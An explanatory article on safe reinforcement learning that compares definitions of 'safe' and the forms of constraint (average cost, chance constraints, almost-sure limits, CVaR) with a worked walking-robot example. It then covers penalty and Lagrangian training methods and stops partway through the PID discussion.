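# Strictly and approximately safe reinforcement learning: what the definitions mean and what each demands of an algorithm

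## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what can "safe" mean in it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to avoid doing damage, or at least to keep the damage within a limit. Researchers have studied it for robots, self-driving cars, medical treatment and, more recently, language models. They have used "safe" for guarantees of very different strength, ranging from few accidents on average after training to no accidents at all, even during training.

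### How an agent learns, and where the danger comes in

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, such as a robot's position and speed, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number called the reward. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward over a run. Later rewards are often discounted, so that a reward arriving t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

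The policy and the environment both involve chance, so the same policy can do well in one run and badly in the next. The aim is therefore usually to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over many runs. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Reinforcement learning suits tasks where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it isn't. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where everyone knows what winning means but few people can write down how to do it.

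At the start the agent does not know how the environment will respond, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot predict. A common method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. This is harmless in a simulated game but can do serious damage on a real machine. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, complain that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions". Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, write that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored them to any reasonable extent.

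An agent can still be dangerous after it has finished learning, because a policy with a high average return can occasionally lead to disaster. García and Fernández reproduce a small example from the 1990s, due to Matthias Heger, with two policies. Apart from a small later reward that is the same for both, the first policy earns 311 on average but only 44 when things go badly, while the second always earns 310. An agent that maximises expected return will choose the first, which looks like a mistake in most applications where something can break.

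The standard remedy is to count harm separately. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, is an MDP with a cost added to it: a number charged for unsafe states or actions, along with a limit d on how much cost is allowed. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

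A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest return. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls policies that earn more than the best feasible one "tempting". If a problem has no tempting policies, meeting the limits doesn't reduce the highest return the agent can earn.

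A walking robot can take two routes to the same place. The short route brings a return of 10, but the robot falls in 2% of runs. The long route brings a return of 6, and the robot never falls. Each fall has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.01 expected falls per run. The short route therefore has an expected cost of 0.02, twice the limit, while the long route has a cost of zero. Whether the robot may ever use the short route depends on what the owner wants the limit to guarantee, and a CMDP in its usual form captures only one kind of guarantee.

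### García and Fernández's definition

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters that the agent performs reasonably well "and/or" keeps to safety constraints during "the learning and/or deployment processes". Later surveys repeatedly refer to this definition.

Each "and/or" in the definition has three readings (one, the other, or both), so the definition covers nine different demands. For example, a problem can demand good performance without setting safety constraints, or the reverse. García and Fernández describe the winner of a 2009 helicopter control competition, an evolutionary method that started from neural networks copied from error-free teachers. The judges scored total reward, and crashes carried large negative rewards, so winning required crashing less, even though nobody set a limit on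 crashes. This still fits the definition, as does a robot that must respect a hard limit on falls but need not perform especially well.

Safety during learning and safety after deployment are just as different. The helicopter competition counted performance only after the learning phase. That suits someone who trains a helicopter in a simulator, but not someone who trains it over a car park, where a crash during learning could hurt people.

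To be fair, García and Fernández wanted a definition broad enough to organise a scattered literature, and breadth helps with that. They sort the methods into two branches. On one branch the designer changes what the agent optimises:

- A worst-case criterion judges a policy by its worst return. It would pick Heger's steady 310, though in a later test on a simulated cliff a learner of this type turned out to be extremely pessimistic.
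- A risk-sensitive criterion trades return against a measure of risk, such as the variance of the return or the probability of reaching an error state, with a parameter for how much the risk matters.
- A constrained criterion keeps some measure of harm within a bound, as in the CMDP.
- A remaining group borrows from finance, for example value-at-risk.

In the other branch, the designer keeps the objective the same and changes how the agent explores. The agent may start from prior knowledge, learn from demonstrations, take advice from a teacher, or use a measure of risk to guide which actions it tries. The teacher can be a human or a simple controller and need not be an expert. García and Fernández note that the branches overlap, since a new objective also changes how the agent explores.

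This taxonomy classifies methods by what the designer changed rather than by what the user gets. The "constrained criterion" category, for example, includes both a limit on average cost and a requirement that the agent can nearly always return home, which protect against different things. The problem has grown since 2015, because a large share of the work has moved into that category. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) cover only the constrained criterion and find seven common versions of it.

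### Other definitions

Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the 2015 wording almost unchanged. Other authors have gone looking for something else. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect five definitions:

- the dictionary's: protected from danger, or unlikely to cause it;
- Wikipedia's, which includes controlling known dangers so as to reach an acceptable level of risk;
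- one from Hans and colleagues, for whom humans label states as safe or unsafe and a safe agent never reaches an unsafe one;
- one on which a safe agent acts, reasons and generalises in line with human desires;
- Moldovan and Abbeel's, on which the agent's mistakes must be reversible.

These definitions conflict. If "fallen over" is an unsafe state, then a single fall makes the robot unsafe by Hans and colleagues' definition. Wikipedia's definition requires someone to set an acceptable number of falls, such as 0.01 per run. Gu and colleagues' summary lists optimising costs, resisting attacks, reducing risk and other items, and ends with controlling agents to be safe, which is circular.

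Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled partway through a run can get back to its home state with probability at least δ, a number that the user picks. Their definition starts from ergodicity, the property that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that any mistake "can be forgiven eventually". Much theory assumes ergodicity, but real environments often lack it. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and a skier who drops into a valley without a lift is stuck there. Moldovan and Abbeel reject a requirement of certain return as too restrictive, because in most environments some very unlucky sequence of events can always break the system. Gu and colleagues leave out the probability when they summarise the requirement as being able to reach each visited state from any other, which makes it sound stronger than it is.

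They also argue against defining safety by labels on states, as Hans and colleagues do. In their counter-example, two policies take the same action in the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. No label on that state or action can be right for both, so they conclude that safety is a property of whole policies. The argument is convincing if the user tolerates some risk, because then it matters how often a policy takes the risk as well as where it goes. If the user tolerates none, a list of forbidden states and actions may well be enough.

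Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call the term "safe RL" "heavily overloaded" and find four ideas in it: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people want, and a way for humans to step in. They keep García and Fernández's definition and add the last two ideas as requirements, though they grant that an emergency stop does not make an agent safe by itself. Like an objective, a cost can fail to match what people want, and every guarantee in this field applies only to the cost as specified. If the cost counts only a robot's own falls, a robot that stays under 0.01 falls per run meets its constraint even if it knocks over a bystander every day.

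### Three questions to ask of any safety claim

One-sentence definitions of safe reinforcement learning tend to combine what the limit applies to, when it applies, and how certain the guarantee is, although these can vary separately.

The limit can apply to the average number of falls over many runs, the chance that a run contains a fall, or the cost at every step. These are different rules, just as a limit on a car's average speed differs from a limit on its speed at every moment, even if the number on the sign is the same. Xu and colleagues distinguish trajectory-wise constraints, which add up cost over a run, from state-wise constraints, which apply at each state.

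**When does the constraint apply?** Training repeatedly revises a policy. In what Xu and colleagues call safe deployment, only the final policy has to meet the constraint, while safe exploration requires every policy produced along the way to meet it. Few methods for limiting expected cost are proven to do so throughout training. Of the representative algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' table that learn by acting in the environment under such a limit, only DOPE has a guarantee during training. Several of the best-known, such as constrained policy optimization (CPO), have no safety guarantee listed.

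How much safety during training matters depends on where the agent learns. An agent that learns from a fixed set of old records does not act during training, so it can't hurt anything until someone deploys it. Neither can an agent that learns in a simulator. An agent that learns by acting in the real world can cause harm as it learns, and *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) states that most learning algorithms let robots make unsafe decisions while exploring.

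*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives a well-known classification of safety into three levels, ranked by how certain it is that a system will satisfy its constraints. At the highest level, the system satisfies them at every step. At the middle level, it satisfies them with a stated probability. At the lowest level, the design only encourages the system to satisfy them, for instance through a penalty.

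The ladder is useful, but it mixes two of the questions. Brunke and colleagues put limits on expected cost on the bottom rung, next to mere penalties. Yet one can prove with certainty that a given policy meets such a limit. The promise is weak because it covers only an average, but the proof may be as strong as any. The phrase "safe with 99% probability" is also ambiguous. It can mean the chance that a run goes well, or the confidence that the learning algorithm, which saw only limited data, returned a policy that deserves its guarantee. A theorem can state both probabilities, so it matters which one the number refers to.

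A promise of safety may be certain, hold with a stated confidence, or rest only on observation. Even a certain promise depends on assumptions, and Brunke and colleagues stress that guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. When accidents are rare, observing none is weak evidence of safety. If the robot walked the short route 100 times, it would have about a 13% chance of never falling (0.98 to the power of 100), and its owner might then conclude that the route was harmless.

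Moldovan and Abbeel's method, for example, limits the chance that the agent cannot return home. This limit applies during exploration, and it is proven to hold if the agent's initial beliefs about its environment are sound.

### Three meanings of "strict"

Authors often use "strict" to present their kind of safety as more serious than other kinds, and they mean at least three different things by it.

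*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) distinguishes two ways of meeting a limit d on a policy's average cost C(π). Relaxed feasibility lets the learned policy exceed the limit by a small tolerance ε, so that C(π) ≤ d + ε, while strict feasibility requires C(π) ≤ d. (The paper writes the constraint as a reward that must stay above a threshold, which is equivalent with the sign flipped.) *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies the same terms to agents that learn by acting in their environment. Strict feasibility is harder to achieve than it sounds, but it limits only the average cost, so a robot with a strictly feasible policy can still fall.

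Wachi and colleagues call a limit "stricter" if the agent must respect it with probability one, so that in effect no run breaches it. This strengthens the requirement much more than removing ε does. They note that it usually increases safety and reduces reward. Even this stricter limit need not apply during training. Sauté RL and Simmer RL, the two algorithms they list for an almost-sure limit on a run's total cost, have guarantees only after learning has converged.

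"Safe" can also mean that the agent never breaches the constraint, even during training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "hard safety guarantees" in this sense. The agent explores only safe actions, which designers ensure by building prior knowledge of the system into the learning process. The survey excludes methods that only verify a policy after it has been learned, although a verified policy might never cause harm in use.

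None of these is simply a stronger version of the others. Xu and colleagues describe both state-wise constraints and safe exploration as stricter than the usual problem, but an algorithm can satisfy either one without the other. For example, it can keep the expected cost of every policy within a limit throughout training while individual runs still exceed that limit. It can also prevent breaches in every run of the finished policy after allowing any number of them during training. "Strictly safe" is best reserved for methods that allow no breach of a stated constraint under stated assumptions, with a note on whether the guarantee covers learning. "Approximately safe" then covers methods that allow breaches up to a stated size or frequency, or that only discourage them.

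The robot's owner could require an average of no more than 0.01 falls per run, with no tolerance above that. She could instead require that the trained robot never fall, or that it never fall from the first day of training onwards. The numbers for the two routes are the same in each case, but the robot does not know them at the start. On the short route it falls once in fifty runs on average, so estimating that 2% rate by walking would take many runs and probably several falls.

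## What is limited: average harm, the chance of harm, or harm at every step?

Suppose the robot has already learned that the short route gives a return of 10 with a 2% chance of a fall, and that the other route gives a return of 6 with no falls. The best policy still depends on what the limit of 0.01 applies to. Some kinds of limit allow the robot to take the short route half the time, while others never allow it.

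### Seven forms of constraint

Wachi and colleagues write out seven forms. In the table, c_t is the cost at step t of a run that ends at step T, U is the set of unsafe states, E is an average over runs and P is a probability. The limit is d, or d_t if it can change from step to step, or δ if it is a probability. The last column gives the robot's best return when every limit is 0.01, assuming that a run lasts 100 steps, a fall costs 1 and ends the run, the only danger on the short route is one icy step, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

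| Limited quantity | Constraint | Robot's best return |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d | 8 |
| Average number of unsafe steps | E[Σ γ^t · 1(s_t in U)] ≤ d | 8 |
| Chance of any unsafe step (joint chance constraint) | P(s_t in U for some t) ≤ δ | 8 |
| Average cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ d_t for every t | 8 |
| Total cost, almost surely | P(Σ γ^t c_t ≤ d) = 1 | 6 |
| Cost at each step, almost surely, fixed limit | P(c_t ≤ d) = 1 for every t | 6 |
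| Cost at each step, almost surely, changing limit | P(c_t ≤ d_t) = 1 for every t | 6 |

To get the 8 for average total cost, let p be the probability that the robot takes the short route on a given run. Its expected return is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and its expected number of falls is 0.02p. The limit of 0.01 means p can be at most 0.5. The best policy therefore chooses between the two routes by a fair coin toss at the start of each run, and has an expected return of 8. Over 10,000 runs, the owner should expect the robot to take the short route about 5,000 times and fall about 100 times.

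This policy uses the whole allowance, because every extra short walk earns more return. The coin is essential, since a robot that made the same choice every time could earn only 6 within the limit. But someone who walks beside the robot on a short-route day still faces a 2% risk of a fall, twice the limit.

*SteinGate* (2026) objects to average limits because they let a policy balance rare catastrophes against many safe runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which itself uses an average limit, acknowledges that single runs can exceed it. Even most runs can exceed it. If 99% of runs exceed the limit by 1% and the rest cause no harm, the average is still just under the limit.

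An almost-sure limit stops the robot from choosing between the routes at random. A fall costs 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.01, so the robot can't take the short route even once in 10,000 walks, because that would leave a small chance of a breach. The return drops to 6, and the expected number of falls drops to zero.

However, how strict an "almost surely" constraint is depends on the cost limit. If the owner set the limit on total cost at 1 instead of 0.01, the constraint would permit one fall in every run. The robot never falls more than once per run, so it would take the short route every time, earn 10, and fall about 200 times in 10,000 runs.

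Four of the forms give the same answer of 8 only because the example is so simple. If a fall didn't end the run and the robot lay on the ground for 50 steps until someone picked it up, the chance of any unsafe step would still be 0.02p, because it depends only on whether the robot falls. The chance constraint would therefore still give a return of 8. But the average number of unsafe steps includes every step on the ground, so it would be 50 times as large, and the average limit would force p down to 0.01 and the return down to 6.04.

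The effect of limiting the average harm at each step depends on how the designer divides the total allowance. If she spreads 0.01 evenly over 100 steps, each step gets 0.0001. Crossing the icy step uses more than this share, so the robot can take the short route in only 0.5% of runs, for a return of 6.02. If the danger were spread evenly along the route, the same division would bring the return back to 8.

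### Why most algorithms limit an average

Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of the average-total-cost form to its resemblance to expected return. Both are averages of sums over steps, so an algorithm can combine them into a single reward, with a weight on the cost, and use existing methods for maximising expected return.

The chance of harm can also be written as an average, but not as an average of a sum. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) expresses both average-cost limits and chance constraints by requiring the average of a function g of the whole run to be at most zero. For an average-cost limit, g is the total cost minus d. For a chance constraint, g is 1 − δ if the run contains an unsafe step and −δ if it doesn't. Under the chance constraint, only the first unsafe step in a run raises g, so the effect of an unsafe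 step depends on what happened earlier, which an ordinary reward for a state and action cannot express.

Chance constraints on a run's total cost are also sensitive to small errors in a model of the environment. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) points out that such errors can change which policies are feasible, because they move probability across the threshold. Suppose a run may cost at most 10, and the model predicts that nearly every run under some policy costs 9.9. If the true costs are 0.2 higher, the average rises by only 0.2, but the chance of a breach goes from almost zero to almost one. The same work notes that the set of feasible policies is generally nonconvex, meaning that a blend of two feasible policies may not be feasible. This makes the best policy harder to find.

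### The worst runs and the worst case

Some definitions limit only the bad runs, which places them between a limit on the average over all runs and a rule for every run. The simplest uses value-at-risk, the lowest cost that a run exceeds with no more than some chosen probability, such as 5%. On the short route, the value-at-risk at 5% is zero because 98% of runs have no fall. It would still be zero if each fall had a cost of 1,000. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) criticizes value-at-risk for ignoring how large the costs in the tail are, and uses conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead.

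CVaR is the average cost over the worst share α of runs. For a total cost Z, the formula is

CVaR = the minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / α }.

Here ν is a cut-off. The formula takes the average amount by which runs exceed ν, divides it by α, and adds ν. The minimum occurs when the share of runs that exceed ν is α.

With α at 5%, the best cut-off for the robot is zero and the CVaR is 0.02p / 0.05, or 0.4p. If the robot always takes the short route, the CVaR is 0.4, because falls make up two-fifths of the worst 5% of runs. A limit of 0.01 on CVaR allows p to be at most 0.025, which gives a return of 6.1 and about five falls in 10,000 runs. For any α, the best return under this limit is 6 + 2α. If α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average and the return is 8. As α shrinks towards zero, the return approaches 6, which is the return under the almost-sure limit.

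The meaning of α in CVaR varies. In the 2015 work, α is the share of runs left out of the tail, so the tail is the worst 1 − α of runs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first defines α as the share of runs in the tail, then uses the opposite convention two formulas later. It also defines CVaR as the average cost of the runs at or above a percentile, which is correct for costs that vary continuously but not for the robot. The robot's 95th-percentile cost is zero and every run costs at least zero, so this definition includes every run and gives the plain average of 0.02p instead of 0.4p.

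A worst-case constraint requires the cost to stay within the limit at every step, for every sequence of disturbances from a set the designer specifies. It doesn't use probabilities. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) assumes the set is bounded and uses it to cover model errors as well as outside forces.

Suppose the robot falls on the short route only when the wind exceeds 10 metres per second, which happens in 2% of runs. If the designer's set includes winds up to 15, the robot must always take the long route. If the set stops at 8, the short route counts as safe, with a return of 10, but the robot still falls in 2% of runs. Choosing the size of the set is therefore as much a safety decision as choosing the limit. A large set can also make the controller too cautious. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) argue in *Bounding Stochastic Safety* that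 worst-case analysis often has this effect, because it guards against hostile sequences of disturbances that are uncommon in practice.

### Which limits imply which

Some of these constraints guarantee others. If costs are never negative and there is no discounting, then:

- A limit d on every run's total cost implies a limit of d on the average total cost, and also a limit of d on the cost at every step. Neither implication works in reverse. Steps that each cost at most d can add up to (T + 1)d.
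- A limit d on CVaR implies a limit of d on the average. It also implies that at most a share α of runs cost more than d. If a larger share did, the worst α would all cost more than d, and so would their average.
- A worst-case constraint implies the corresponding almost-sure one, provided that the real disturbances stay inside the designer's set.

The most useful implication connects averages to chances. Boole's inequality states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Apply it to the events "step t is unsafe":

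P(any unsafe step) ≤ Σ P(step t is unsafe) = E[number of unsafe steps].

If a policy has at most δ unsafe steps per run on average, the chance that a run contains any unsafe step is at most δ. Wachi and colleagues call the limit on the average a conservative approximation of the chance constraint, because any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the chance constraint, though it may rule out some policies that the chance constraint allows.

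The conservative version, which limits the average number of unsafe steps, can reject many policies that meet the limit on the chance of harm. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) shows that the average number of unsafe steps is at most T + 1 times the chance of having any, because a run has only T + 1 steps. Over 1,000 steps, a policy with a 5% chance of any unsafe step could average anywhere from 0.05 to 50 unsafe steps, and the conservative version accepts it only if the average is 0.05.

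Chen and colleagues also prove that the return lost this way is at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ is the rate at which return rises when the average limit is loosened slightly to allow a larger share of unsafe steps. For the robot that stays down for 50 steps, this bound is 3.96, about twice the true loss of 1.96 (a return of 6.04 instead of 8). At δ = 0 the two constraints are the same.

They then compared the two kinds of limit in a simulated moon landing, where the target was for the craft to keep its speed below 0.9 at every step in 95% of landings. Without a constraint, 84.3% of landings met the speed limit. Training with an average limit raised this to 89.0%, and two versions of their method for chance constraints reached 93.3% and 95.3%. This is decent evidence that training directly on the chance constraint helps. By Boole's inequality, any policy that met the conservative average limit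 would be safe in at least 95% of landings, so either the average limit in the experiment was looser or training failed to meet it.

Discounting also breaks the implication. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 500 counts for only 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. A robot that fell at step 500 of every run would satisfy a limit of 0.01 on its expected discounted cost. Discounting makes sense for rewards that are worth less when they come later, but a fall doesn't seem to matter less because the robot had been walking for longer.

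### Turning a total limit into a limit at every step

A limit on a whole run is awkward for an agent that chooses one action at a time. The solution is to keep track of how much of the budget is left. Let b_t be the budget remaining before step t. It starts at d, and after each step

b_(t+1) = (b_t − c_t) / γ.

Without discounting, the remaining budget falls by the amount of each cost as it occurs. With discounting, what is left after each subtraction is also multiplied by 1/γ, because later costs count for less.

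A limit d on the total cost of a run is equivalent to a limit at each step. The total is within d exactly when the budget left at the end is not negative. Because costs are never negative, a budget that falls below zero stays below zero. The final budget is therefore non-negative exactly when the cost of each step is at most the budget remaining before it, that is, when c_t ≤ b_t at every step.

For example, suppose the robot may stumble at most three times in a run. It may take a risky shortcut after two stumbles, when it has a budget of one, but not after three, when its budget is zero, even if its position and speed are the same. The agent must therefore treat the remaining budget as part of its state, as Sauté RL does.

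Schoellig and colleagues point out that some states satisfy every constraint now but make a later breach unavoidable, so the agent has to look ahead and stay out of them. For example, a robot that has used up its budget halfway across the ice may have no way to avoid a fourth stumble.

Wachi and colleagues use the budget argument to reduce their list to two general problems. They claim that a changing limit on the average cost at each step covers both average forms, and that a changing almost-sure limit at each step covers the other almost-sure forms. The reduction works for the almost-sure forms once the state includes the budget. For the average forms, the limit at each step has to be the *expected* remaining budget, which depends on the policy.

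This matters because a designer normally sets the limits before she knows the policy, and no fixed schedule of per-step limits allows exactly the same policies as a limit on the average total. Suppose the short route has two icy patches, at steps 40 and 60, and the total limit is 0.01 expected falls. One policy has all 0.01 at step 40, and another has all 0.01 at step 60. Both meet the total limit, so an equivalent schedule would have to allow at least 0.01 at each of the two steps. But it would then also allow a policy with 0.01 at both, which breaks the total limit. The designer can choose a stricter schedule whose limits add up to 0.01, which is safe but gives up some return, as the even division above did.

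### Three levels of safety, and the length of a run

The highest of Brunke and colleagues' three levels requires c_t ≤ d at every step for every constraint. The middle level requires P(c_t ≤ d) ≥ p at every step, with a separate probability p for each constraint. At the lowest level, the design may either permit c_t ≤ d + ε and penalize the excess ε, or limit only the expected total cost.

A large penalty may not change what the robot does. Suppose the owner sets no limit but subtracts 100 from the return for each fall. The short route then has an expected return of 10 − 0.02 × 100, or 8, which is still higher than the long route's 6, so the robot takes the short route every time. It switches to the long route only when the penalty exceeds 200.

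The middle level, a limit on the chance of harm, applies to one step at a time. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, the chance that 1,000 steps are all safe is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the steps are not independent, the same per-step probability allows a chance as high as 99.9%, when all the unsafe steps fall in the same 0.1% of runs, or as low as zero, when every run has exactly one unsafe step.

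By Boole's inequality, the chance of a breach during a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step. A run of 1,000 steps therefore has at least a 99% chance of no breach if the chance of a breach at each step is at most 0.00001. With ten separate constraints, it is enough to limit the chance of breaching each one to 0.000001 per step.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this argument to driving. Its guarantee covers the next n steps. Adding up the failure probabilities of successive blocks bounds the chance of failure on a longer trip, and this bound grows at most in proportion to time. Such bounds become useless over long enough periods. If each block of ten steps had a 1% chance of failure, the bound for 1,000 steps would be 100%.

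A designer can avoid this by starting from the probability of staying safe over a whole period. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) uses this probability to derive a condition that a controller can check at each moment. The controller still looks only an instant ahead, but it protects the chance that the whole run is safe, rather than just one step.

### When noise rules out a hard constraint

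Some environments make the highest level impossible, however cautious the agent is. In an example from Cosner and colleagues, the agent picks a number u at each step, and the next state is u plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The state is safe if it lies between −1 and 1. The best choice is always u = 0, the middle of the safe range, but the noise still pushes the state out of that range about 32% of the time. The chance of staying safe for ten steps is around 2%.

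Widening the safe set makes a breach rarer but not impossible, because normally distributed noise is unbounded, meaning it can exceed any finite number. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that a system exposed to unbounded disturbances will leave any bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever.

*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires only that the probability of leaving the safe set within N steps stays below a chosen ε. This is the joint chance constraint again, and the bound covers only those N steps.

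The alternative is to assume a bound on the noise. In Cosner and colleagues' example, suppose the safe set runs from −5 to 5 and the designer assumes that the noise never reaches 5 in either direction. Aiming at the middle then satisfies the hard constraint forever. If the noise is actually normal, it exceeds 5 about once in 1.7 million steps, so a controller that acts 100 times a second would break the constraint roughly every five hours.

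## How do algorithms learn to be approximately safe?

It was easy to work out that the robot should toss a coin because we knew the returns and the chance of a fall. A learning algorithm isn't given these values, so it can only run a policy, record the rewards and costs, and adjust the policy. Most algorithms that limit an average cost do this by multiplying the cost by a weight and subtracting the result from the reward, and the hard part is finding the right weight.

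### A fixed penalty

The simplest approach is to pick a number β, replace the reward r with r − βc, and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. With a penalty below 200 per fall, the walking robot learns to take the route where it sometimes falls, which breaks the limit. With a penalty above 200, it learns to take the other route, for a return of only 6. At exactly 200, both routes are worth 6 after the penalty, so choosing between them with a fair coin scores the same as any other mixture. No fixed penalty therefore singles out the best policy, and the designer would have to know the 2% fall rate to calculate the 200.

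*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how hard it can be to set the penalty for unsafe behavior. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone smaller than the circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs for leaving the zone. With a penalty of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

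The right penalty also depends on the units of reward and cost. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), where an agent is rewarded for exploring widely, β had to increase to get similar behaviour when the cost of stepping into a hole was lowered. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, for any chosen risk tolerance, the optimal policy stays within that tolerance if the penalty is large enough. But the theorem establishes only that such a penalty exists, and setting β very high can produce an agent that does nothing useful.

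A designer can instead penalise only the excess over the limit, but then the shape of the penalty matters. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, usually match the constrained problem only as β goes to infinity. If the robot's penalty is β times the squared excess, the best policy exceeds the limit by 100/β once β is at least 10,000. Even when β is 100,000, the policy exceeds the limit by 10%.

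A penalty proportional to the excess works better here because any β above 200 makes the fair coin the best policy. P3O, one of the penalty methods that *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews, has a similar guarantee for a large enough finite coefficient, although its practical version relies on approximations from samples. The designer still has to guess what is large enough, and *CSPO* warns that large coefficients make learning noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

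*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties, but grants that a penalty is often more natural when the designer wants to discourage something or trade it off, rather than impose a firm requirement. A robot's electricity use probably fits this description, but avoiding falls may be a firm requirement.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method lets the algorithm find the price. It uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on cost that can never be negative, and combines return and cost in one formula:

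L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The task is then to find the policy that maximises L when λ is chosen, for each policy, to make L as small as possible. This has the same solution as the original problem. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ pushes L down without bound. If a policy is within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The policy that maximises this smallest value of L is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return. Researchers call this a saddle-point problem because the solution is a maximum over policies and a minimum over λ.

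In a CMDP, reversing the order, so that λ is chosen first and the policy second, does not change the optimal value. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, then L = 6 + 4p − λ(0.02p − 0.01). For each λ, the robot chooses p to maximize L. This maximum is smallest at λ = 200, where it equals 8, the return of the best feasible policy.

The algorithm doesn't solve for this point directly. It alternates two small updates:

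1. It holds λ fixed, runs the current policy, and adjusts the policy to earn more of the combined reward r − λc.
2. It compares the measured cost with the limit and sets λ to max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

Implementations usually train one neural network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost, as *SGPC* (2026) describes. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) keeps the two predictions separate because λ may change quickly, and a single prediction of r − λc would go out of date whenever it did. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't cause a huge change in the policy. The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method can work with popular algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization). The PPO version is called PPO-Lag.

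Suppose the robot starts with p = 0.5 and λ = 150. Let each policy update change p by 0.1 times the slope of L, which is 4 − 0.02λ, and let η be 10,000, which has to be large because the excesses are thousandths of a fall. In the first update the slope is 4 − 3 = 1, so p rises to 0.6. The robot now expects 0.012 falls per run, 0.002 above the limit, and λ rises by 20 to 170. The first four updates go like this:

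| Update | λ before | Short-route probability p | Expected falls | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.600 | 0.0120 | 170 |
| 2 | 170 | 0.660 | 0.0132 | 202 |
| 3 | 202 | 0.656 | 0.0131 | 233 |
| 4 | 233 | 0.590 | 0.0118 | 251 |

After the second update, λ is above 200, which is high enough to discourage the short route. But the robot's cost is still above the limit, so λ keeps rising. The cost falls below the limit in the fifth update, but by then λ is far too high, and by the seventh update the robot takes the short route only 34% of the time. Then λ drops below 200 and the robot gradually returns to the short route. With these step sizes, a cycle takes about ten updates and the swings never die out.

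### Damping the swings

λ lags behind the cost because it is a running total of past excesses. It keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit, and peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. Stooke and colleagues point out that engineers call this integral control, and that a badly tuned integral controller makes the cost and λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. They saw the same pattern when training a simulated four-legged robot.

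Their analysis starts from older work on neural networks by Platt and Barr. For a constraint that must hold exactly, with g as the excess and x as the policy's parameters, the two updates together behave like

x″ + A x′ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0,

where α is the speed of the λ update and A depends on how sharply the objective and cost curve. This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring, with A as the friction. For the walking robot, return and cost are both straight lines in p, so A is zero and there is no friction.

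One might try simply raising η. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments this made the swings smaller and faster until they vanished, but λ then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less. Their alternative is PID control, a standard technique in engineering that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. With I as the running total of excesses, which can't go below zero, the price becomes

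λ = max(0, K_P (C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_previous)).

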